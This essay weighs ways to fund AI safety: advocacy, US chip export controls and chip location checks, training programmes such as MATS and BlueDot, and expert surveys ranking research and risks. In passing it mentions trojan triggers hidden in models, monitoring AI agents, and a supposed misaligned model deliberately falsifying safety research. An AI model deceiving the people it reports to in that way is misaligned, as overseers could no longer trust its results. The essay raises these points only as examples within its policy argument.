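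Demanding a ban also risks leading lawmakers to dismiss the whole subject as extreme. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Many who favour audits or pacing would disagree, and a minister could use that disagreement as an excuse to wait. But an ambitious demand can also make a modest one look reasonable. The British government rejected the ban while exploring narrower measures, which is consistent with this effect, though it might have explored them anyway.

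There is better evidence that warnings have advertised AI's power. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, had got many people interested in building advanced AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know why it was started.

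That particular harm is harder to repeat, because few investors had thought about advanced AI in 2010, but by 2026 they hardly needed a campaign to convince them it was valuable. The same mistake is now more likely with governments. An official who hears that superintelligence could overpower any state may want a ban, or may want to build it before a rival does. ControlAI presents superintelligence as a threat to national security, so it has to make clear that the threat would remain even if a friendly country built it.

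Michael Dickens relies on studies of protests to answer the fear of backfire. Such studies are difficult because large protests happen where support is already strong. Some researchers get around this by comparing rainy places with dry ones, since rain keeps protesters at home but has little else to do with politics. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) made this comparison for 15 April 2009, the day of rallies by the conservative Tea Party movement. Dry weather led to larger rallies and then to more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from the dry districts also voted more conservatively.

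Violence may reverse the effect of a protest. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. Using rainfall data to isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he estimated that they moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans.

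These studies are good evidence that protest does not inherently put the public off, but they are less useful for AI. Civil rights and taxes were familiar issues on which the parties differed, and researchers could measure success in votes for one party. A campaign for an AI law needs votes from both. The studies also don't address Altman's point about Yudkowsky, because a protest can win over most of the public and still persuade a few rich people to start a company.

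## Export controls on AI chips

A government that already has the legal powers can act in days, while persuading legislators can take years. On Monday 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and they took effect that Thursday. The chipmakers Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. In California, by comparison, 23 months passed between the first frontier AI bill and the date the first legal duties took effect.

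A government can loosen controls just as easily. Eleven months before the November rule, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that US rules had barred.

### Why chips are a point of control

Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually running for weeks or months. Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because they are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the scanners that print their finest patterns. A government with power over any of these companies can limit how much computing a rival country gets.

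The US has used this power since October 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department decides who gets a licence.

The November rule deals with two ways around this requirement. Some Chinese companies designed their own chips and had foreign factories make them. Those factories now need a US licence for any such chip above a certain performance. Other companies rented computing power in data centres outside China. A data centre operator may now need a licence even for chips it already has, if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

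### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. The US government was to receive a 25 percent fee. A rule published in January 2026 required officials to review each licence application individually, instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

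The Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, about 26 percent of the 3.4 million the companies had asked to ship. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though both are now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Licensing records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish these in November.

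Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. None had shipped by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

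The December decision therefore changed much less than the number of approvals suggests. It is also hard to measure what the controls achieve, because the Chinese government itself kept most of the chips out when the US lifted part of its ban.

### A scandal and a defence bill

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the allegation. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, and Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Jensen Huang admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November. Lau and colleagues recount that the board reinstated him 11 days later,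 after Trump lobbied the directors.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

Supporters of chip controls already had complete proposals when the scandal broke, unlike the employees who signed the July letter on pacing. They had also learned from a defeat. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. According to Lawfare, negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists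 to fight it.

This time lawmakers tried to attach three bills to the defence bill. By 11 November the Senate's version contained all three, while the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had passed a House committee 42 to 2 in January. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks endorsed criticism of the Act at that time. By November the White House was contributing provisions to the Act, though it had not endorsed any of the three bills.

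The bills had support before the scandal, so its most likely effect was to make it harder for Nvidia and the White House to remove them again.

They were close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on the day of Huang's hearing to include them in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The same day, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step to combine the bill with money to keep the government open after 11 December.

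Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune said the text might appear that weekend, but that the parties had not settled a dispute over funding for offensive operations against Iran. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip provisions are likely to pass, though the unrelated dispute over Iran could still delay them.

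### Location checks and a sales ban

| Bill | What it controls | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips sent abroad | Sellers must make it possible to check where the chips are |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales to China and other countries of concern | No sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months |
| MATCH Act | Machines for making chips | The US negotiates with its allies, then imposes limits on their companies itself |

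The Chip Security Act addresses chips that are sold legally to a country such as Singapore and then moved to China. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. Later drafts require less. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows a year and requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. An amendment by the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a study of which mechanisms might work. Under the version that Eastland describes, a system for monitoring inventory would also qualify.

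One way to check a chip's location is to time its response to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the response arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

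The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, although nobody has yet shown that the software would work against a determined smuggler.

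As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block an AI chip export licence by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The president could veto the resolution, which limits Congress's power to stop a sale.

The latest version adds an outright ban on selling Blackwell-class chips. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe a draft with a permanent ban. Both report that the legislation would also restrict remote access to these chips. Congress had not published the final text in early December, so the length of the ban remained uncertain.

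The ban would change little at first, since Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China. Its main value is that it would be harder to reverse than current policy. Officials reversed the H200 policy without a vote in Congress, but only another law could end this ban early. Location checks would be new, so they might change more in practice.

Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding chip restrictions, so more spending on lobbying for the ban would probably add little. A donor could do more by paying engineers to test location checks, because the Commerce Department will have to decide which ones are good enough.

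### How much computing the controls withhold

Estimates of smuggling vary by more than a factor of ten. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Because smugglers hide their sales, researchers have to estimate them from indirect evidence.

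Smuggling does not seem to have come close to cancelling the effect of the controls. According to licence records, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips in about six months, and the median estimate for a full year of smuggling is only about 4 percent of that. The requests may exceed real demand, because a company that expects officials to cut its order has a reason to ask for more. But even if real demand was half the amount requested, smuggling would have met only about 8 percent of it.

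China's own chips matter more. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His estimate and the 2025 shipment figure could both be right if Huawei was selling from stock, but an official who relied on his estimate would have underestimated how many chips Chinese companies were getting.

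None of these numbers shows how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the controls. A count of chips inside China also leaves out the computing power its companies rent abroad. Moonshot's cancelled contract shows that renting abroad was a real source of computing power until November, but not how large a source it was.

### Would a lead make AI safer?

The controls could keep China well behind without making AI safer. Supporters argue that a lead gives careful developers time. A company a year ahead of its nearest rival can stop for three months to fix a safety problem and stay ahead, which would be hard with a lead of only one month. Some safety campaigners accept this argument, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the federal ban on state AI laws, backs the AI OVERWATCH Act.

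The argument assumes that the leader will use the time for caution, but the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic has promised its most demanding safeguards if it has a clear lead, but it can be ahead of Chinese companies without being ahead of OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either company paused training in the summer of 2026 because China had fallen behind.

Many politicians who support controls want America to lead in AI for its own sake. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that Nvidia had endangered "America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). A government with this goal may use any extra time the lead gives it to develop AI faster. Controls would do more for safety if American law also required developers to use that time well, for example by passing an audit before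 they continued.

If the US and China ever agreed to slow AI development, chip tracking could also help each check that the other was complying, because large groups of chips are among the few things an inspector could count. Location checks might therefore become one of the tools for pacing that the July letter asked for. However, inspectors couldn't tell from a chip's location whether it was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The American system also wouldn't cover Huawei's chips, so it would verify less as China made more of its own, and China would have to accept separate checks on those.

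Critics say the controls are one reason China makes more chips. The Townhall article compares them with a 1998 law its author voted for, which put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered.

Huawei's growth fits this account, but China's own policies suggest that the controls are only part of the cause. In 2026 China restricted imports of the H200 even though the US was willing to sell it, and its plan to rely less on foreign technology, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015. Lifting the controls now would probably not end that effort. Advanced chips may also be harder to make without foreign help than satellites were, which is why the MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines.

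It is harder to say whether controls harm cooperation. In September, while controls were in force, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Trump then met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. Controls evidently don't prevent talks, although the talks might have gone further without them.

The US could also offer China better chips in return for limits that both sides can verify. A ban written into law would make this harder. It would stop a president from allowing chip sales in return for a fee, but also from trading chips for a safety agreement, without first going back to Congress.

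## Training programmes and research grants

Donors have put large sums into field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who will work on AI safety. They have done so because a training programme needs no government's permission and its graduates keep what they have learned, whereas a president can end export controls with a single decision. It is hard to find out how many of these people would have entered the field without the help.

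### The MATS fellowship

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, has trained new safety researchers in Berkeley and London since the winter of 2021–22. It had 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 fellowship. Applicants choose one or more tracks, such as biosecurity or policy, after reading about the mentors' research. They don't need experience in machine learning if they reason well and show promise as researchers. MATS also looks for policy professionals who understand how government works and know enough about the technology.

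MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on research under a mentor, who may work at an AI company or a research group such as Redwood Research. According to MATS, research managers check on progress, help with stalled projects and give career advice. In 2026 MATS added a ten-week autumn fellowship, bringing the number of fellowships to three a year.

Fellows in the winter 2027 MATS programme receive $6,400 a month, or about $18,000 for the 12 weeks. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, or $44,000 over the programme. MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel, staff and offices. A reasonable guess for the total cost is $80,000 to $100,000 per technical fellow. Many then stay for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, which may take the total past $150,000.

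The lead time is moderate. Applications for winter 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, and the fellowship ends seven months later, on 10 April 2027. A fellow who gets a full extension will not need a permanent job until spring 2028. Fellows' research during the programme could be useful earlier, but most of the benefit MATS hopes for comes from their later careers.

### What fellows do afterwards

MATS reports that 75 percent of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. It earlier reported that 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 worked in the field. The share may be lower now simply because recent graduates need more time to find a job, or because the number of jobs has not kept up with the number of graduates.

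In a 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, a category that includes safety teams at AI companies. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one of the 72 was working on making AI more capable, as were two alumni who answered later.

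The first two groups make up 78 percent of those who replied. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't reply worked in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them did. People with a good job to report are probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be somewhat below 78 percent. Independent researchers also range from productive scientists with long grants to people between jobs.

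### What would they have done otherwise?

The survey asked alumni to judge this themselves. Of those who answered the question about publications, 78 percent said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum anyone can write for. Eight percent of those who had advanced in a job application said MATS had not helped them do so. Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, so the stipend did not bring them to AI safety, though the mentors may have.

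MATS could learn more by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery. Suppose 100 of them competed for 50 places and, two years later, 75 percent of the admitted group and 50 percent of the rejected group had AI safety jobs. In this invented example, the fellowship would have raised the chance of such a job by an estimated 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 43 points. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than asking graduates what they would have done without the fellowship.

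Even a good lottery would not show whether a MATS graduate who gets a job has displaced another candidate, which may happen if employers have a fixed number of openings. In that case, the fellowship improves the field only by as much as the graduate is better than the displaced candidate. A lottery would also tend to miss rare successes. One alumnus told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and Apollo now has evaluators at OpenAI. If the claim is right, that one outcome may matter more than dozens of ordinary jobs, but a lottery among 100 people could easily include no founder of an important organisation.

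### A cheaper course and the size of the field

BlueDot Impact offers free online courses to far more people. It says each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. The organisation reports on its website that it has trained more than 10,000 people with a staff of 20, and has raised $71 million, of which it has passed on $12.6 million in grants. If it had spent all the rest on training, the cost would be about $5,800 a person, but the true cost is lower because some of the money is for future years.

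BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. At $5,800 per graduate, that would be about $23,000 per role, much less than the cost of a single MATS fellowship. But the two organisations count different things. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and "impactful" is a looser description than working in AI safety. Some people may also take a BlueDot course, become MATS fellows and then get jobs. Both organisations will reasonably count those jobs as successes, so a donor who adds their results together will count the same people twice.

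Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work, compared with about 400 people in 2022. He listed organisations that describe their work as AI safety and estimated the staff of each, so the total leaves out many academics and engineers who do related work under another name. Some of the growth may also come from a more complete list. The number has probably risen since, because training programmes have expanded.

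If a quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 trainees had found full-time work in AI safety, they would outnumber McAleese's estimate of the whole field by more than two to one. Either most trainees do not count as graduates, or many of the "impactful roles" are outside the field as he defines it. The MATS figures are easier to reconcile with his estimate. MATS says it had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and three-quarters of them would be about 335 people, or 30 percent of McAleese's total. A programme that supplies so much of a small field matters a great deal, even if many of its fellows would have joined anyway.

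### Counting research years

Counting jobs treats a brilliant professor and a struggling beginner as equals. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, tried to correct for this with a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) that meets these conditions:

- A research scientist of average ability in machine learning does the work, at the peak of their productivity.
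- The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.
- The work happens now.

Other work counts for more or less. A year on a topic that the centre considers ten times as relevant counts as ten years. A professor's year also counts as ten, while an engineer's or a doctoral student's counts as a tenth. For each participant, the centre calculates:

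research years = type of researcher × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it. In the centre's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists, who each then spend 1 percent of the next 60 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Without any discounts, each scientist adds 0.6 research years, so the programme adds 60, or 600 per million dollars.

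The centre applied this method to three events for professional researchers. The first was a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal can trigger in a model. The others were a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The table shows how the estimated research years changed as the centre added each adjustment.

| Event | Cost | All participants equal | Weighted by type of researcher | Weighted by ability and relevance | After discounts (final) | Final years per $1 million |
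|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $65,000 | 120 | 45 | 360 | 26 | 390 |
| Social | $5,200 | 180 | 400 | 2,100 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 340 | 710 | 5,200 | 360 | 3,300 |

Per dollar, the social produced about 74 times as many research years as the competition. Two assumptions account for almost all of this difference. The competition cost 12 times as much, and it attracted many engineers while the social attracted professors and scientists, which accounts for another factor of six. Differences in attendance and relevance roughly cancel out. The discounts reduce all three results about 14-fold, so they don't affect the ranking.

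The workshop also shows why the average return can mislead a donor. The centre estimated that the workshop would still produce 250 research years with $75,000 less in prize money. The last $75,000 therefore added only 110 research years, or about 1,500 per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average.

### Why the social may not be the best buy

The centre also estimated the return from paying an outstanding scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year. It assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and that the topic was ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. After small discounts, this came to 84 research years, or 170 per million dollars. It would be very surprising if a party were 170 times as cost-effective as hiring such a scientist.

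The result depends on a very small change in many people. The centre assumed that an event made the average participant's later research more relevant by roughly 0.05 to 0.1, on a scale where adversarial robustness scores 1. It applied this change to whole careers and counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than about five minutes. The social cost about $15 a head and had some 350 guests, so by this estimate each guest added over 0.4 research years. Nobody compared the guests' research before and after the social with that of similar researchers who didn't attend. Instead, the centre asked people who ran such programmes for their impressions, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent.

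The social would fall just below the workshop if the true effect was a tenth of the assumed one, and would come last if it was a hundredth. The centre acknowledges that a result could differ more than a thousandfold between two reasonable opinions about which research is relevant, and experts disagree about which topics matter most.

The centre therefore warned against ranking programmes by these numbers alone and described its assumptions as first guesses. It also pointed out that socials are hard to expand, since a donor with $1 million cannot hold 190 of them at NeurIPS and expect new professors at each. The model leaves out how programmes help each other, for example when someone meets a mentor at a social and then enters a workshop. It also counts only research, so a lobbyist who gets a safety law passed scores zero.

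The method still helps show where people disagree. Someone who doubts the result for the social can point to the assumed change in relevance and suggest another number, which is harder to do with a general claim that networking is valuable.

### Money, mentors or jobs

Money no longer seems to be the main limit for the largest organisations. Most of their funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of its grants. Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.4 million for MATS in June 2024, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. MATS received a grant of nearly $40 million in 2025, but this may cover more years, so MATS's annual income has probably not grown twelvefold.

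Good Ventures lists a grant of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot. Redwood Research, which once received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy for general support, received $36.6 million in 2025, and Good Ventures lists another $1.1 million for projects with outside researchers. The large 2025 grants to these three organisations total about $102 million, not far below the $117 million that the two AI election networks say they spent in 2026. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025.

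In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months and said that it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Newly wealthy AI company employees may soon add to this funding. But groups that the big funders avoid are still short of money, as the closure of the Center for AI Policy showed.

Mentors are harder to find. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The least helpful mentors were generally those with little time or experience. A mentor who gives each of three fellows five hours a week for 12 weeks spends 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. Three programmes a year would take more than a quarter of the mentor's working time. The best mentors are also among the best researchers, so a larger fellowship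 takes more of their time away from research.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In the same survey, 39 percent of alumni wanted job recommendations, and one had applied for AI safety positions for years and begun to doubt that it was worthwhile. Yet there are too few auditors to examine even the leading AI companies. Both can be true if employers mainly want people with experience. For example, an organisation can't easily send a recent graduate to challenge Anthropic's account of its own risks.

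The field therefore seems most limited by its supply of experienced people, whom it needs both to teach and to fill senior posts. More fellowships will eventually produce some, but recruiting people who already have relevant experience, such as security engineers, financial auditors or former officials, may be quicker. MATS's interest in policy professionals is a step in this direction. A donor could also pay for a mentor's assistant, or compensate an employer for the time its staff spend teaching.

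### When AI does the research

AI may change the value of this training. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that its model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the job many novices hope to get.

AI may take over much of safety research too. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do alignment research. The study included ten target failures and 28 human researchers, and Anthropic attached a caveat to comparing people with agents. Such comparisons are hard to make fair because agents can work all night and try many ideas at once, so the result depends on how much time and computing each side gets. Researchers given a list of target failures also know where to look, but much of the difficulty in safety work is recognising a problem that isn't on any list, like the one OpenAI's staff missed before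 the Hugging Face attack.

Automation can both raise and lower the return on training. A researcher who can direct a team of agents gets more done, so each additional good researcher is worth more. But if agents take over coding and routine experiments, beginners have less to contribute and fewer simple tasks to learn from. The benefit therefore shifts towards people who can choose good research questions and recognise when an answer is wrong.

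The value of research also depends on when it happens. The Center for AI Safety discounted research by 20 percent for each year of delay, partly because early researchers can shape a young field. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Discounts of all kinds, including this one, cut the estimated benefit of the centre's own summer course for undergraduates 53-fold, from 340 research years to 6.4, compared with 14-fold for the events for professionals. Someone who expects AI agents to take over most research within a few years might use a rate of 50 percent, which would make one research year today worth 256 in eight years' time.

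Others think that later research will be more valuable, because the most useful experiments need more advanced models. If the value of research rises by 20 percent a year, a year of research done eight years from now will be worth more than four done today. This view is reasonable for some problems, but it assumes that people will still have time to act on the results.

### Computing time or novices?

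Some of the money for training could instead buy computing time for researchers with a proven record, who can use it within days and need no mentor. The $100,000 that might pay for one fellowship could run many experiments or AI agents. If agents soon match a typical beginner, the donor will have paid for months of training for work that agents do more cheaply.

MATS has begun to spend more on computing. In summer 2026 it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For winter 2027 the stipend is about $18,000, and technical fellows can use up to $44,000 of computing, about two and a half times the stipend.

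The main reply is that someone has to check what the agents produce, just as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to check their AI assistants' analysis. A misaligned model might even falsify safety research on purpose, in which case more computing would produce more false results. Computing time also cannot fill jobs that require an independent person, such as an evaluator at OpenAI or an official in a new regulator. Finally, computing time can be used only once, whereas a trained researcher can keep working for decades.

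The value of that last advantage depends on the deadline. Suppose a fellowship costs $100,000 and raises the chance that someone enters the field by 25 percentage points, as in the imaginary lottery. If a new researcher would have 18 months to work before the deadline, the fellowship adds an average of 0.375 working years, at about $267,000 per working year. With ten years left, it adds an average of 2.5 working years, at $40,000 each. In both cases, employers must also pay salaries. For the nearer deadline, a grant to an established researcher who lacks computing time looks better than training a novice, unless the trainee already has most of the skills for a job that is hard to fill.

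Donors can choose more than one. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals offered funding ranging from quick grants for access to AI models to start-up money for new organisations. It makes sense to ask each research group what it lacks. A group with more ideas than computing power can spend a grant on computing at once, but one whose AI agents produce results faster than its staff can check them needs another experienced researcher.

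## How specialists rank the options

A donor can learn how to help a research group by asking what it lacks, but not whether the money would do more good in a campaign for a law. Donors often turn to specialists for that comparison. Researchers have published several surveys and forecasts since 2023, but no panel has yet compared laws, company rules, elections, testing and training by what the next dollar would achieve.

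One early attempt was Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which Open Philanthropy commissioned. An "intermediate goal" was more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a particular project. Getting companies to accept outside audits would be one. According to its *Publications* page, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it believed knew the subject. Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the results only on request, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. The survey also predates California's first frontier AI bill, so respondents had little experience of most levers.

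### Which research topics deserve money

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which kinds of technical research deserve more funding. They divided the field into 105 topics. Respondents chose the areas they knew and rated each topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
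- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

A topic's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. These are some of the 76 topics that received enough ratings:

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
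| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 44 | Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
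| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Six of the top ten topics were about better tests of dangerous abilities, and the theory of deep learning ranked last. The wording may have raised the ranking of tests, because measurable progress is easier to show with a new test than with a new theory.

The exact order means little. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. The topic now ranked sixth, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, is a safer choice. Sixteen people rated it, and their ratings agreed more closely than those for any other topic.

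Another 29 topics received too few ratings to rank, including auditing methods and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Illinois now requires audits, and METR has studied automated research inside Anthropic, so the lack of a ranking is no reason for a donor to dismiss these two topics.

The respondents also had a stake in the answers. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly researchers who had led important papers on each topic and asked them to rate areas they knew. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether they favoured their own work. There is some evidence that they didn't always. The three people who rated the mathematics of training had chosen deep learning theory as one of their areas, yet gave the topic an average of 2 for importance.

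The ranking also depends on the budget. Controlling access to model weights scored among the highest for importance, but respondents doubted that $10 million could achieve much. This fits RAND's finding that companies cannot yet protect their weights from the most capable states. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for such problems, so a government might reasonably start with topics that a small foundation should avoid.

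The survey closed 16 months before the Hugging Face attack, and some of its results now look farsighted: monitoring agents came fourth, and security among groups of agents came eighth. But the survey deliberately left out policy, so it doesn't show how specialists would rate ways of making a company use such tools.

### Which risks are worst, and who should act

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's ratings and reasons and may change their answers.

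*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts familiar with it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

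They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average estimated chance of catastrophe for four of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
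| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, only five stayed above 10 percent, but none fell below 5 percent.

The estimate for unsafe competition fell by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other three. The experts may therefore think that races between companies are comparatively easy to restrain. But the estimates are imprecise, and Saeri and colleagues did not define the pragmatic measures any further, so one expert may have imagined voluntary audits and another an international treaty. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a donor can't use the study to value a particular lever.

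The probabilities are hard to interpret. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be about 71 percent, even with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined figure and think the risks are probably linked, which would lower it. The definition of catastrophe also equates a $100 billion loss with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. An expert thinking of financial losses could therefore give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths.

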